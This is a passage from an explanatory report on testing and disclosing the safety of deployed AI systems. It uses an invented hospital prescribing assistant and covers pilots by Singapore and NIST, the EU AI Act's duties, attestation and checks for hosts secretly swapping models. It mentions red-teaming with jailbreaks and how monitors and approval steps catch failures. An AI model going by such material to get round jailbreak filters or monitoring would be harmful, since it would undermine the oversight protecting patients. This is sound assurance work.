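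Testers seldom used standard benchmarks, except for content safety. They wrote test cases for the particular application, simulated rare situations or attacked the system. For an anti-money-laundering assistant, the testing firm Resaro altered 100 ordinary queries, for example by introducing errors or removing values. Most testers used a few hundred cases, but two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours.

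The test at Changi General Hospital shows why it helps to look inside an application. The hospital's software summarises medical reports and recommends a follow-up schedule for each patient. A summary can be fluent and nearly complete but useless if it gets the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report wrong. The obvious test compares the final output with an expert's version. The testing firm, Softserve, added two more:

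1. It compared the facts that the model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts.
2. It put the extracted facts through the fixed decision tree in the medical guideline and compared the result with the application's recommendation.

When a recommendation is wrong, these tests help show whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They ran as ordinary scripts, so they didn't depend on a second language model's judgement.

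Most testers used language models as judges, and many also used human reviewers, often to check those judges. The two counts are 13 and 14, but the foundation's text and table disagree about which is which. The foundation warns that an automated judge can fail without anyone noticing and needs continued monitoring.

Finding or creating realistic test data was the most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing in five, and in four the testers couldn't see enough of the application's intermediate steps. Ten testers preferred their own platforms but found them hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. During the pilot, testers couldn't test with data from live use, which is the best evidence of what people type.

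The pilot can show that outsiders are able to test a working application within weeks, but it can't show how many of the 17 applications were safe, because IMDA and the foundation didn't ask to see the test results. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for tester accreditation and for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and was still running in 2026, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

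### Three ways of testing in NIST's pilot

NIST's pilot, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), published scores that let readers compare different ways of testing the same application. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications planned meals, planned trips or gave information about television series without spoilers. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for riskier ones. A spoiler, for example, stood for private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

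According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing checks claimed abilities, red teaming tries to provoke failures, and field testing looks at the effects of regular use. The model tests used only three to eight prepared prompts per task. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51 people took part as red teamers and 19 as field testers. Testers answered questionnaires, and annotators judged the conversations.

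NIST converted the answers and judgements into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The table gives the scores for three of the applications. Each application did a different task, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Application | Prepared prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
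| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television guide looked safest with prepared prompts and riskiest with ordinary users, and the meal planner showed the opposite pattern. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner's users may have missed problems the annotators saw, that the model may handle prepared prompts badly, or that those prompts may not resemble real use. They also caution that the meal planner's high score comes from a small sample. For the travel planner, red teaming and field testing both turned up out-of-date information, but the prepared prompts turned up none. A hospital that relied on only one method could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

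Users' reports can mislead too. NIST (2025) reports that field testers' answers about whether the television guide had revealed spoilers produced a risk score of 0.0, but annotators' judgements of rule violations in the field tests produced 3.26. People who haven't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, though part of the gap could arise because annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation. Even so, asking doctors whether the assistant has made mistakes is a poor substitute for checking its output.

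The annotators didn't find their task easy either. In one set of judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In a second set, which NIST calls calibrated, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Violations made up 29% of the clear answers in the first set and 18% in the second. The sets may cover different conversations, which could explain the difference, but a site assessor should still train annotators before they start.

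NIST doesn't rank the applications, partly because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. It also tested them through an API, not at customers' sites. The NIST plan for the pilot says the field tests take place in "pseudo-real world conditions", so a tester planning an imaginary trip may check the train times less carefully than a real traveller would. Organisations that want to try the approach now have a planning manual, which NIST lists with a date of September 2026.

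### Local validation in hospitals

Hospitals learned before chatbots arrived that a model's published performance may not hold on their own wards. Epic, a large American supplier of patient record software, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

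Researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%, but at Michigan the researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

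A study of one health system can't show how the model performed elsewhere, which is a good reason for hospitals to validate it locally. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey data from 2023 and found that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that encourages local validation and continued monitoring. A 2024 federal rule requires healthcare providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and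 reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients, but it does not require them to test the tools' accuracy locally.

Hospitals often begin with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. This gives realistic data without exposing patients to the model's mistakes. But it can't show what doctors would do with the output. An assistant that drafts letters is also harder to score than a sepsis model, because the records don't contain one correct letter to compare each draft with.

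### Noticing problems between assessments

An assessment covers a few weeks, so the hospital needs a way to notice problems afterwards. *Continuous monitoring* tracks figures from live use, such as how often the filter blocks a request or how long doctors take to approve an order. AI Verify Foundation also suggests observing where people ignore or overrule the output. Monitoring is good at detecting sudden changes, but it misses errors that nobody recognises, and the figures can be ambiguous. If doctors correct 8% of draft orders in January and 2% in June, the assistant may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

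*Seeded test cases* can help distinguish the two. The hospital mixes orders containing known errors, written for invented patients, with real orders and counts how many of the errors doctors catch. If doctors stop 31 out of 40 wrong doses, the approval step catches roughly three quarters of errors of that kind. The method measures only the kinds of error that testers thought to include, and doctors who recognise the invented patients will look more carefully than usual. Frequent seeding may also keep doctors more alert, which is good for patients but inflates the measured catch rate. The pharmacy needs a dependable way to remove any seeded orders that doctors approve.

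With *replay*, the hospital runs last month's logged requests through a new configuration before it goes live and compares the results with the old ones. This preserves the real mix of requests, including the misspellings and half-finished records that testers find hard to invent. But if the new configuration asks a question where the old one gave an answer, the log contains no reply. The hospital also has to restore each patient's record as it was at the time, and disconnect the tools because the replay could otherwise order the drugs again. Replay can't cover requests that nobody logged, or those that a newly connected children's ward will make next month.

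The log should therefore include more than prompts and answers. Zhou and colleagues' system records every check's decision, the rule it applied, the evidence it used and the outcome, even when the check lets a request through. Investigators need the entries for allowed requests after a harmful answer has reached somebody.

### Covering thousands of deployers

A developer may have thousands of customers. Suppose 5,000 sites run agents that can change records, and each assessment takes 75 hours, the middle of the range for many of the pairs in Singapore's pilot. Testing every site would take 375,000 hours, about a year's work for 230 people. A full assessment of controls would probably take longer than the pilot's tests did. Testing every site would tell each customer about its own system, but at this scale some of the results would be out of date before the assessors had finished.

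Testing a random sample costs far less than testing every site and can show how common a problem is across the whole group. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen sites have no working approval step, the share of all 5,000 without one is probably between 12% and 28%. A developer could use that estimate to decide whether to take over the control. But the other 4,900 customers learn nothing specific about their own sites, and a sample of 100 could easily miss the three sites with the most dangerous set-ups.

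Assessors who choose sites by risk first visit those whose agents can order drugs or move money. This should prevent more harm per visit, but the results can't be generalised to other sites. If 40% of the riskiest sites fail, the failure rate among the rest could be 5% or 60%. The ranking also depends on what customers have declared, so a customer who has wrongly described an agent as read-only will be ranked near the bottom.

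The remaining option is to test common templates. If 300 hospitals have bought the same assistant from one software firm, an assessor can examine the shared parts thoroughly once and then make shorter visits to check what each hospital has changed. However, any flaw the assessor misses in the shared parts will be present at all 300 hospitals. Five of the 17 applications in Singapore's first pilot came from suppliers who intended them for business clients, so those tests were closer to template tests than to assessments of the eventual sites. Assessors may still have much to check at each site. In a later case, Fourtitude and Dynamo AI tested a customer service chatbot for risks that included religious, racial and royalty-related sensitivities. They learned that deployers can't "copy-paste" guardrails from one context to another, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections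 insights and readiness for 2026*.

A sensible programme would combine these approaches. Assessors could test each widely used template, visit every site where a failure could kill or ruin somebody, and randomly sample the rest, including sites that seem harmless, to check whether the risk ranking works. They should draw the sample themselves and record how many sites refuse, because customers who volunteer are likely to be better prepared than those who don't. They also need a complete list of sites, and perhaps no single company has one. The developer knows its direct customers and the cloud providers know theirs, but nobody has a list of everyone who runs an open-weight model.

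### Objections to testing at customers' sites

The most obvious objection is cost, especially for small organisations. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the testers in Singapore's pilot, complained about the cost and complexity of testing for those without deep expertise or large security budgets. A hospital can spread some of the cost by reusing test cases after each change and sharing them with other hospitals. Deployers can also match the effort to the risk. A clinic whose assistant only drafts letters might ask its own staff to run twenty cases a month, which would be more than many clinics do now, though it wouldn't be independent assurance. Voroshilov's invented asset manager is a harder case because its agent can email clients and it relies on a part-time consultant. A firm like that probably needs a supplier that builds the controls into the product and pays for a template assessment.

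There are also too few qualified assessors, and the lack of agreed measures makes this worse because each assessor has to devise new ones. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a May 2026 report arguing that AI has no independent quality framework comparable to crash-test ratings for cars. Resaro sells testing, but other participants in Singapore made similar complaints. Hospitals can reduce their need for specialist assessors by dividing the work. Pharmacists can derive the hazards and judge the doses, internal auditors can check approvals and alerts, and AI specialists can concentrate on attacks and the model itself. Some of the shortage would remain. AI Verify Foundation found that deployers underestimated how much of their own experts' time testing would take, and hospital pharmacists usually have plenty of other work.

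Privacy is a serious concern because the best test data are real patients' records. An assessor can use invented patients for most tests and run the rest inside the hospital's network, so that only counts and anonymised examples leave it. Invented records tend to be too tidy, so Voroshilov had to add duplicates, blanks and contradictions. A hospital's own staff could copy such faults from real records into invented ones without identifying anybody.

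Testing a live system can also do harm. A test order might reach a patient, or an attack might spread to somebody else's computers, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The assessor should run dangerous tests on a copy with no outside connections, and should confirm the isolation before starting. Test addresses can also end in ".invalid", as Voroshilov's did, so that they can't lead to a real mailbox. A copy may differ from the live system, so the assessor should compare their settings and finish with a few harmless checks on the live one. Some risk remains, but leaving the system untested could also harm patients, because the hospital is already using it.

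Finally, a provider's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. An assessor who sends several hundred jailbreaks through the hospital's account could trigger the provider's misuse monitoring, and a suspension would leave the wards without the assistant. Much of the assessment avoids this problem because it tests the hospital's own controls. For the rest, the assessor can ask the developer and the cloud provider for written permission that specifies the dates, the methods and a separate test account.

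Some suppliers let outsiders red-team their controls. According to Voica, Synthesia let NIST do this with its trust and safety processes. Voica also argues that customers should be able to write a supplier's obligations into the contract and verify that the supplier meets them. Before signing, a large hospital group could ask for a standing right to test, but a small clinic may have to accept the standard terms. If the supplier refuses permission to test, the assessor should list the controls that went untested as a result.

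## What developers and deployers would have to disclose

The hospital's insurer, its patients and other hospitals considering the same assistant usually see only what the companies choose to publish, which may not include an assessor's list of untested controls. To judge whether a developer's test results apply to a particular site, they would need information from both the developer and the deployer.

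### What outsiders need from the developer

The developer should disclose the exact configuration it tested, including the model version, access route, instructions, tools, filter settings and dates. If a hospital knows the developer tested in English, with the standard filter and without tools, it can see which of its own settings the test result doesn't cover.

The hospital also needs to know which controls are active on its access route and who runs them. If it moves from the developer's API to a cloud provider, it may lose one filter and gain another. The hospital can't tell from a general statement such as "we monitor for misuse" whether anybody would notice a stolen key.

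Customers can change many settings, so the developer should list these with their defaults. HubSpot, which sells customer management software, lets businesses build AI agents with its Breeze product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, reports that a person must approve the agents' actions by default, but that customers can also set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. The default alone therefore doesn't show how many Breeze agents wait for approval. HubSpot could presumably count them, and AI developers could do the same for their own settings.

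Outsiders need to know how many exemptions a developer has granted and of what kind. A total of 200 could mean that 200 customers have stopped the developer from keeping their prompts, or that 200 have switched off a filter. The developer should also report how much traffic the exempt accounts send, because one large bank can send more traffic than a hundred clinics.

The share of use under each configuration is most informative when reported with the effectiveness of the controls there. Suppose a developer reports that its filter stops 98% of harmful requests. That could mean 98% in every configuration. If exempt accounts send 5% of the harmful requests, it could also mean 99.8% on standard terms and only 64% from exempt accounts. A bank with an exemption would want to know which rate applies to it. Nobody knows exactly how many harmful requests arrive, so the developer should run the same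 test set in each configuration and report the shares of ordinary traffic separately. OpenAI's claim to monitor "most" deployment settings would have a definite meaning if it came with these shares.

All of this can go out of date, so customers need notice of changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored a related kind of document, the policies in which twelve AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, though the scores measure what the documents promise, not what the companies do. Some commitments had weakened from one version to the next, and without a change log outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a change was a sensible adaptation or a retreat. A dated log with a reason for each change takes little work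 to keep. Developers may have to make urgent security repairs before giving notice.

### What outsiders need from the deployer

A deployer's disclosure should start with a dated configuration record, because test results and incidents mean little unless readers know which set-up they came from. This record is fairly easy to produce for some systems, such as the one Zhou and colleagues built, which keeps its moderation rules, thresholds and verification settings in a configuration that the deployer controls, separate from the model. In a hospital, the settings may be spread across the cloud provider's console, the hospital's own software and individual wards, so somebody has to collect them.

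Outsiders also need evidence that the hospital operates the complementary customer controls, such as a statement that from May to October the assistant sent 4,812 orders, six of them without approval. Such a statement may embarrass the hospital more than a copy of its approval policy would, but it is far more useful to an insurer.

Test results should include the number of trials and failures, the tester's name, the configuration and anything the tester left out. "No failures found" means little without the number of trials. After 20 trials without a failure, for example, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 14%.

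Finally, the hospital would disclose its incidents, the period they cover, the number of requests in that period and how it defines an incident. It should count near misses, such as wrong doses that a pharmacist caught, separately. It should also explain how it finds incidents, because a hospital that reports no near misses may not be looking for them, and may be less safe than one that reports eleven.

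### What companies publish now

Public information about agents falls well short of these lists. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of their 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and they found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The gaps were largest for enterprise agents, which businesses set up for their own work and which most resemble the hospital's assistant. For those, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

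Developers usually publish safety results in a *system card*, which describes a product's tests and safeguards. Only four of the 30 agents had a card about the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere, Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so which cards qualify may be a matter of judgement.

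OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent reports tests of jailbreaks, invented facts, fairness, compliance with usage policies, autonomy, and dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because OpenAI supplies the model, the software around it and the virtual computer the agent works on, it can test something close to what customers use. This isn't possible when a hospital builds its own software around an OpenAI model.

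Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Even a complete entry may not describe what a particular customer runs, however, because each customer can set up the product differently. For products that let customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues made a reasonable choice for a survey and recorded the most capable version that users could readily configure, along with its default settings.

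HubSpot's disclosures for Breeze are more typical of business software. The company lists certifications such as SOC 2 and reports that an outside firm tested the product by trying to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues could find neither the methods nor the results. They also note that HubSpot can't foresee every use of Breeze and that its customers can't inspect the underlying model. *Further Details*, the AI Agent Index's summary of the project, attributes much of the difficulty of evaluating agents to such chains of companies, in which nobody is clearly responsible for the whole.

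A company with an empty entry may still have run tests, because the survey recorded only public information and what developers supplied by email. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some products will also have changed since December 2025.

Disclosure about models may be getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report lists impact after deployment among the major gaps. These scores are only rough evidence of a trend, because the average can also fall when the questions get harder or the companies in the sample change.

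### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some disclosure. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed some of the Act's duties and rewrote others. Under the Act, a company that develops a model is the model's "provider", a firm that builds a system around the model is the system's provider, and an organisation that uses the system is its "deployer". A hospital that builds its own assistant can therefore be both provider and deployer.

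#### Documentation about the model

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found, and give this documentation to the authorities on request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). They must also give information to firms that want to build the model into their own systems, though they may protect trade secrets.

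Annex XII lists the minimum content of that information, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its release date and how it interacts with other software, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the information is meant to let these firms understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own legal duties. That should help a hospital that builds its own assistant. If the hospital buys one, Article 53 entitles the software firm, but not the hospital, to the information.

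Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter commits them to keep this documentation up to date and give it to firms that build on their models, according to ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. Developers of models with systemic risks must also give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, according to Stelling and colleagues. These documents describe the model or the developer, so they are not evidence about any particular customer's site.

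#### Duties along the supply chain

Article 25 covers companies that turn somebody else's system into a high-risk one. For example, a hospital might buy an assistant for drafting letters and connect it to the pharmacy. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the hospital becomes its provider. Under the Omnibus, the vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital targeted access for testing where relevant to compliance. This could help an assessor whom the vendor's terms would otherwise prevent from testing. But the vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified, perhaps in a single sentence of its terms, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

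Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus lets authorities impose fines for breaches of both duties.

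#### Duties of deployers

Article 26 comes closest to producing evidence about a particular site. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only logs "under their control", as quoted in Mishcon's *Article 26*, so a hospital whose supplier holds all the logs may have no logs to keep. Under Article 27, public bodies and some other deployers must also assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights.

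| Duty | Who must act | Applies from | Evidence about one site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII: documentation of the model | Model developer | 2 August 2025 | No |
| Code of Practice: keeping that documentation current | Developers that sign | Voluntary | No |
| Article 25: documents, failure modes and access for testing | Provider of a system that a customer makes high-risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only if the customer uses the access to test its own system |
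| Article 25: written agreements | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, but the terms can make site tests possible |
| Article 26: oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports | Deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| Article 27: assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Public bodies and some other deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, about expected effects more than working controls |

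The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that starts using its assistant in 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore stay exempt indefinitely.

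The prescribing assistant might not count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the definition of a safety component excludes AI that only assists users or improves efficiency, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health. A prescribing assistant seems to fit the second description. But a safety component is high-risk only if EU law also requires an outside body to check the product it belongs to.

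Different regulators may also see different parts of the evidence. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and many of the systems that the same companies build on them. It can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and order companies to keep data. But a hospital with no corporate connection to the developer remains under national supervision, and the national authority could ask for the hospital's logs without having seen the developer's test results.

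None of the duties in the table requires a developer to publish its exemptions, the share of use under each configuration or how effective its controls are in each. None of them requires the hospital to publish its test results either. The hospital may have to create logs and incident reports that outsiders never see.

### Checking disclosures by technical means

Companies can also make some disclosures harder to fake. Three technical methods are available, but each proves less than its name might suggest.

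#### Signed configuration records

To sign a configuration record, the hospital's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a character of the record. It then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If an independent service adds the time, readers also know that the record existed by then. This makes it difficult to rewrite the record after an accident.

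The signature doesn't show that the record is true, because it would still be valid if the hospital signed a statement that its filter was on when it was off. Of the 30 agents in the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed the requests it sent to websites. A shop can use that signature to confirm where an order came from, but still can't tell from it whether the user wanted the order.

#### Hardware attestation

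An auditor could use hardware attestation to check a developer's monitoring software from outside. The method relies on a secret key that the chip maker builds into the processor. When protected software starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of that software. The auditor sends the processor a fresh random number, and the processor signs the fingerprint together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. The auditor then compares the fingerprint with that of the version they examined.

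If the fingerprints match, a genuine processor loaded that version, provided the chip maker is trustworthy and nobody has broken the chip's protection. But the match doesn't show that monitoring software detects misuse well. It also doesn't cover systems outside the protected computer, such as the hospital's pharmacy system, or settings that the software reads later, unless the designers included those settings in the fingerprint.

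#### Tests of which model an API serves

The company that hosts a model could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned copy or a different model altogether. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the auditor's task as deciding whether the answers come from the advertised model, with few false accusations and few missed substitutions.

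*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the answers from the host. The auditor sends prompts to the host, then runs the advertised model on their own computers to calculate how likely it would be to give each answer. Answers that the real model would almost never give are suspicious. The auditor needs the model's weights to run it, so the method suits open-weight models. For a closed model, the auditor would need the developer's cooperation.

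The test is hardest when a host uses a cheaper model for only some of the answers. If that model answers a random 5% of requests, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 test prompts will reach it. With 100 prompts, that chance falls below 1%, but the auditor still has to recognise about five answers from the cheaper model among the hundred.

Honest hosts can also look dishonest, because they make choices that change the model's answers and usually don't document them. They choose how much randomness to allow and whether to penalise repetition, and they may add a hidden system prompt. A suspicious result is therefore a reason to question the host, but it doesn't prove fraud.

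*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that outside auditors often see only a fixed interface and can't control the prompts or inspect the logs. It also says that tests based only on a model's output are often unreliable when a host substitutes models in realistic ways. Even a clear pass covers only the answers tested. The host could change models the next day, and the result shows little about the hospital's filters or tools. None of these methods can show that a doctor read the dose before approving it.

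### Who should see what

Disclosure can help attackers. Criminals could use a public list of the banks that have switched off a filter to choose targets, and knowing the exact threshold at which an alarm goes off would help them stay below it. But secrecy also harms defenders, because a bank that doesn't know its filter is weak on its access route has no reason to add another.

Companies can avoid most of this conflict by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't establish justified trust in the most advanced AI, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. In some cases, they would show regulators the same full audit report that the company's board receives. The same approach could work for the developer's information:

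| Information | Auditors | Regulators | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Everything, including the test cases | Everything except secret test cases | Enough to compare with their own settings | Version, route and main settings |
| Controls on each route | Design and thresholds | Design, and thresholds on request | Controls on their own route | A list for each route |
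| Settings and defaults | All | All | All | All |
| Exemptions | Names, reasons and dates | Exact numbers, and names on request | Their own exemptions | Numbers in bands |
| Use and effectiveness by configuration | Raw data | Exact figures | Figures for their own configuration | Rounded figures for the main routes |
| Changes | Full history | All important changes | Notice in advance where possible | A dated log |

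Deployers likewise need to match what they disclose to who receives it. The hospital could show its assessor the full configuration record, give its insurer the test results, and tell the developer about any incident that involved the model. Patients would get a short description of what the assistant does, who checks it and where to complain.

Disclosure can also expose customers. If a developer reports that one hospital in a small country has an exemption, people there may be able to guess which one. Incident reports can identify patients, and a hospital that counts its mistakes honestly may look worse than a careless one. Reporting ranges such as "fewer than ten" protects small groups but can hide a serious problem, because one of the customers counted might be the country's largest bank. Regulators should therefore get the exact numbers even where the public doesn't.

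Small firms may struggle with the paperwork. The EU is preparing a simplified documentation form for small companies that provide high-risk systems, and the AI Office must develop a questionnaire to help deployers assess effects on fundamental rights. Cloud providers could save their customers more work by generating the configuration record automatically from settings they already hold. A clinic whose AI assistant only drafts letters might then need to add only one page. But Voroshilov's experiment with a small asset manager suggests that size alone shouldn't excuse a firm.

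When only certain readers can see the details, the public has to trust auditors and regulators to read the confidential parts properly, and a developer could label something a security secret because it is embarrassing. The developer should therefore publish a list of what it has withheld, with a reason for each item, and the auditor should confirm that the reasons are genuine.

### A specimen disclosure

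The specimen below covers a prescribing assistant on two hospital wards, in the version that the hospital's board and insurer might see. The organisations and figures are invented. The developer's figure of 97% comes from another route with a different filter, so it is weak evidence about these wards. The hospital's own results are less favourable but more useful, and show that doctors missed more than a fifth of the planted wrong doses and pharmacists caught most of those.

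| Supplied by | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Configuration tested | Model M, version 4.2; developer's API on standard terms; standard filter; English text; no tools; 3–21 August 2026 |
| Developer | Controls on the hospital's route | Trained refusals. The cloud provider runs the filter and misuse monitoring; the developer sees no traffic |
| Developer | Settings customers may change | Filter strictness (default: medium); retention (default: 30 days); tools (default: none); customer's own log (default: off) |
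| Developer | Exemptions | 214 accounts without retention and 9 without the filter, on the developer's own API. Cloud provider's exemptions: unknown |
| Developer | Share of use, July–September 2026 | Own app 46%; API on standard terms 31%; cloud providers 15%; API without retention 6%; other 2% |
| Developer | Effectiveness | The filter stopped 1,940 of 2,000 harmful test requests (97%) on standard terms. No results for cloud providers |
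| Developer | Changes | 30 days' notice, except for urgent repairs. Latest change: new filter version on 14 September, after the tests above |
| Hospital | Configuration record | Exported and signed on 2 November 2026. Model M, version 4.2, through a cloud provider; instructions, version 17; tools that read the current patient's record and draft an order; medium filter; no retention by the provider; hospital log kept for 180 days |
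| Hospital | Doctor's approval | 4,812 orders from May to October. Six went out without approval during a failure on 12 July. Since 15 July the software has held all orders when the approval service fails |
| Hospital | Response to alerts | Three test alerts. Staff suspended the assistant within 30 minutes twice; on a Sunday they took four hours. Weekend rota under review |
| Hospital | Tests by an outside assessor, 5–16 October | None of 300 test orders reached a copy of the pharmacy system without approval (95% upper limit: about 1%). Doctors stopped 31 of 40 planted wrong doses, and pharmacists stopped 7 of the other 9 |
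| Hospital | Incidents, May–October | One patient received a wrong dose and recovered. Pharmacists caught 11 other wrong doses. Sources: staff reports and a monthly check of 200 orders |
| Hospital | Not tested | Children's prescriptions; dictated requests; the cloud provider's filter, because the provider refused permission |
| Hospital | Expiry | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the model version, instructions, tools, filter or wards change |
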